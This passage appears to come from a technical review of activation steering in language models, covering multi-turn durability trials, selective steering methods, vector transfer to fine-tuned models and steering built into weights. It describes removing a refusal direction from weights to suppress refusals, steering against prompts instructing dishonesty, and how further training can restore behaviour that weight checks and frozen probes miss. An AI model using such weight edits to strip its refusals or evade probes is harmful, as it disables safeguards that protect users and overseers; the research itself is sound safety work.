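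The multi-turn trial used ten-turn conversations, probably with Gemma 2 9B, judging by the resources used for training. The researchers specified a concept once, and two language models scored its presence in each reply from 0 to 2. With the adaptive method, the score fell from 1.55 in the first turn to 1.13 in the second and 0.69 in the tenth. With an instruction in the first user message instead, the score fell from 1.44 to 0.64 to 0.20 over the same turns, close to the 0.16 without any instruction.

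The researchers also gave the model the same requests one at a time. The adaptive method scored 0.65 lower in turns 2 to 10 than on these single requests, so harder requests later in the conversation don't explain the loss.

Much of the problem came from training the network only on single requests. The researchers trained another version on data in which half the requests followed one to four unrelated earlier turns. Its overall score, which combines the concept, relevance to the request and fluency, stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the ten turns, while the original version's score dropped to 0.75 by the tenth. The longer examples increased training from about 4 to 12 GPU-hours.

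An operator could also repeat the instruction in every user message. When the researchers did this, prompting alone scored 1.34 overall in the tenth turn, about as well as the retrained network. Adding the original network raised the score to 1.47. The steering method's large advantage over prompting therefore depends on giving the instruction only once.

### Occupational roles over 30 turns

In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) compared steering with prompting over 30 turns. They used six occupational roles, including a corporate lawyer, a law professor and a cashier. To compute each role vector, they asked the model the same questions under the role's prompt and its default prompt, then subtracted the default activations from the role activations. They ran 18 conversations per method on each model. A language model scored how well each reply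 fitted the role, from 0 to 3.

| Model | Method | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt and vector | 2.44 | 2.24 |

On Qwen, the vector's rate of decline did not differ significantly from the prompt's (p = 0.071). Combining the two worked best at first but declined faster, and the advantage had disappeared by the end. On Llama, the vector declined slightly more slowly than the prompt (p = 0.049), probably because it started from a lower success rate. In the first turn, it produced a fully successful reply in only 11.1% of conversations, compared with 44.4% for the prompt.

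The trial is too small to show that steering and prompting are equally durable. The 95% interval for Qwen includes the possibility that the vector loses up to 0.0087 points less per turn than the prompt. Over 29 turns, that difference would add up to 0.25 points, which is more than the prompted role lost in total.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also reused the keys and values from earlier steered replies to test whether the cache was responsible for the role's decline. On both models, the role declined at a rate indistinguishable from that under ordinary steering, so the cache does not seem to have been the main cause here, although the small sample limits this conclusion too.

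### Steering only the activations that need it

Adding the same vector to every token also pushes activations that are already where the engineer wants them. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared constant addition with two methods that first measure how far an activation extends along the steering direction. If the activation is below a boundary, one method moves it to a fixed target value and the other reflects it across the boundary. Both leave activations above the boundary unchanged.

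The table shows an example with a boundary of 2, a target of 5 and a constant addition of 4.

| Position before steering | Constant addition | Target value | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 5.8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, and used steering to counteract those prompts. The honesty test had 20 five-turn conversations in which a simulated user asked about failures the model was supposed to hide. The compassion test had 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress. A language model scored each reply for the trait and for coherence.

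All three methods restored honesty and compassion, and the effect lasted throughout the conversations. The methods differed more in the quality of the text. In the compassion test, coherence declined with constant addition but not with the other two methods. In both tests, constant addition caused the most repetition of earlier sentences and phrases, and reflection caused the least. Some repetition builds up in any long conversation, so the trials included unsteered conversations for comparison.

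The boundary comes from a logistic probe, so both selective methods depend on a frozen probe and can fail when it does. In the honesty tests on Llama, activations from ordinary test questions lay near or below the boundary, so the target method steered text that needed no correction, and the model did worse on general tests. If a conversation reversed the probe's output, as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the method could leave dishonest replies alone and steer honest ones.

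### One long answer with little steering

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) found that steering lost none of its effect in a long answer by a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Vitenko wanted to stop Qwen3-1.7B from rechecking its work unnecessarily, and added a vector only at paragraph breaks, where the model often begins a check with a word such as "Wait". These breaks make up about 3% to 5% of tokens.

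Steering nearly eliminated paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt. In answers to 120 questions, mostly school mathematics, their share fell from 41.8% to 0.4% among the sixth to tenth paragraphs and from 46.8% to 0% among the 31st to 50th. A random vector of the same length had little effect. Steering also made answers much shorter, so fewer reached the later paragraphs. The count covers only English expressions of doubt, and the steered model sometimes switched to Chinese in other tests.

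Vitenko then separated the effect of the cache from that of the text by running each of 789 steered answers through the model twice with the same words, once with steering and once without. The probability of the token immediately after a steered break changed by a median factor of 793. For the other tokens, which steering could affect only through the cache, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2.

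This happened even though each added vector had the same norm as the activation it changed. Strong steering therefore does not necessarily build up through the cache if it is applied rarely enough. The result covers single answers, and a conversation of many turns would contain more steered tokens.

### Why some methods last longer

The trials used different models, measures and steering strengths, so comparing them can only suggest why some methods keep working. Infrequent steering seems to help keep the text fluent, but it isn't essential. Xenos and colleagues' subspace method steers every generated token, and most replies were still fluent after 20 turns.

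Adapting steering to the current activation also helps. Herbster and colleagues provide the best evidence because their three methods share a direction. But the intended effect can still fade. The network in *DIAL* adapts at every token, yet its concept score fell by more than half in ten turns. Training on longer inputs largely fixed this without other changes to the method.

The best layer for steering a single reply may not be the best for a long conversation, and the multi-turn trials did not compare layers. In single replies, constant addition for compassion worked best at layer 29 of Llama's 80 layers. At high strengths, coherence fell sharply beyond layer 30.

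### Failures without any drift

A steering vector may be unreliable even on prompts like those used to derive it. Braun studied this in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering worked better for some behaviours than others, and its effect also varied between questions about the same behaviour.

The variation depends partly on how well the training examples agree. For each pair of examples, Braun subtracted the activation without the behaviour from the one with it, then measured the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector, which is the average of all the differences. If two pairs give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it.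 Higher similarities predicted more reliable steering, as did better separation along the vector between activations with and without the behaviour.

Measuring how stable and distinct a steering vector is can't replace testing its effect on behaviour. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues computed each role vector 30 times on Llama and got nearly the same direction each time, and this direction was clearly distinct from those for other roles. Yet steering raised the share of successful single replies by at most 7 percentage points. On Qwen the average gain reached 22.8 points, but the role-specific effect ranged from 3.3 to 50 points across the six roles.

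An operator therefore needs to know how often a vector fails on single prompts before attributing failures in long conversations to drift. Suppose a vector works on 70 of 100 prompts when each comes alone, and on 60 of the same 100 after a ten-turn conversation. The conversation accounts for a net increase of 10 failures, not for all 40. The comparison should use the same prompts both times. It should also include unsteered replies, because the model's ordinary behaviour may change over the conversation too.

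### Old vectors on new weights

Some steering vectors keep working after the model has changed. Herbster and colleagues computed an honesty vector on the original Llama-3.3-70B and applied it to a version fine-tuned on risky financial data. The fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on MASK, an honesty test, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering raised the score to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with reflection. Steering the original model with the same vector had given 81.2% and 75.5%, so the vector lost little of its effect.

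Herbster and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. Their result does not establish this, because an old vector can still steer after a rotation, as persona vectors from early in a model's training did. Fine-tuning can also move a safety direction, as Du and colleagues found for refusal.

Realignment can carry a steering vector to a different model. Vitenko fitted ridge maps between Qwen3-1.7B and three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. The mapped vector shortened answers to mathematics questions by 30% to 35%, while random vectors mapped the same way lengthened them. Vitenko had to choose a new strength for each model, much as an operator has to set a new threshold for a realigned probe. The steered models' accuracy on competition problems fell by 3 to 6 percentage points, so an operator should also check for side effects.

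### Steering built into the weights

Engineers can make some kinds of steering permanent by changing the weights. To remove a direction *v* of length 1 from a block's output, they can replace its output weights W with

W′ = (I − *vv*ᵀ)W.

The new output has no component along *v* for any input. Engineers can also strengthen a direction by adding a multiple of *vv*ᵀW instead of subtracting *vv*ᵀW.

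*Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, tested whether such changes survive ordinary further training. In five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the researchers suppressed refusal by removing one direction and shortened answers by strengthening another. They then trained the models further, either on example answers or with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer.

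The steered behaviour lasted unless the new training data contradicted it, in which case it weakened. But further training undid less than 2% of the change to the weights in every case, even where much of the original behaviour returned. The researchers infer that the models had developed other ways of producing the original behaviour.

For example, suppose a block marks harmful requests by writing 4 into the first coordinate of the activation, and later layers produce a refusal when that value is high. Engineers set that coordinate to zero in the block's output, and the refusals stop. Fine-tuning on examples of refusals could then train the block to write 4 into the second coordinate and the later layers to respond to that instead. The engineers' change would still keep the first coordinate at zero, but the model would refuse again.

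A check of the weights alone would therefore pass a model whose behaviour had reverted, and a frozen probe on the first coordinate would also miss the change. A safety measure built into the weights, such as Chhabra and colleagues' refusal direction, could lose its effect in the same way. A developer who builds in such a direction should retest the model's refusals after any further training, especially if the new data include answers to requests it ought to refuse.
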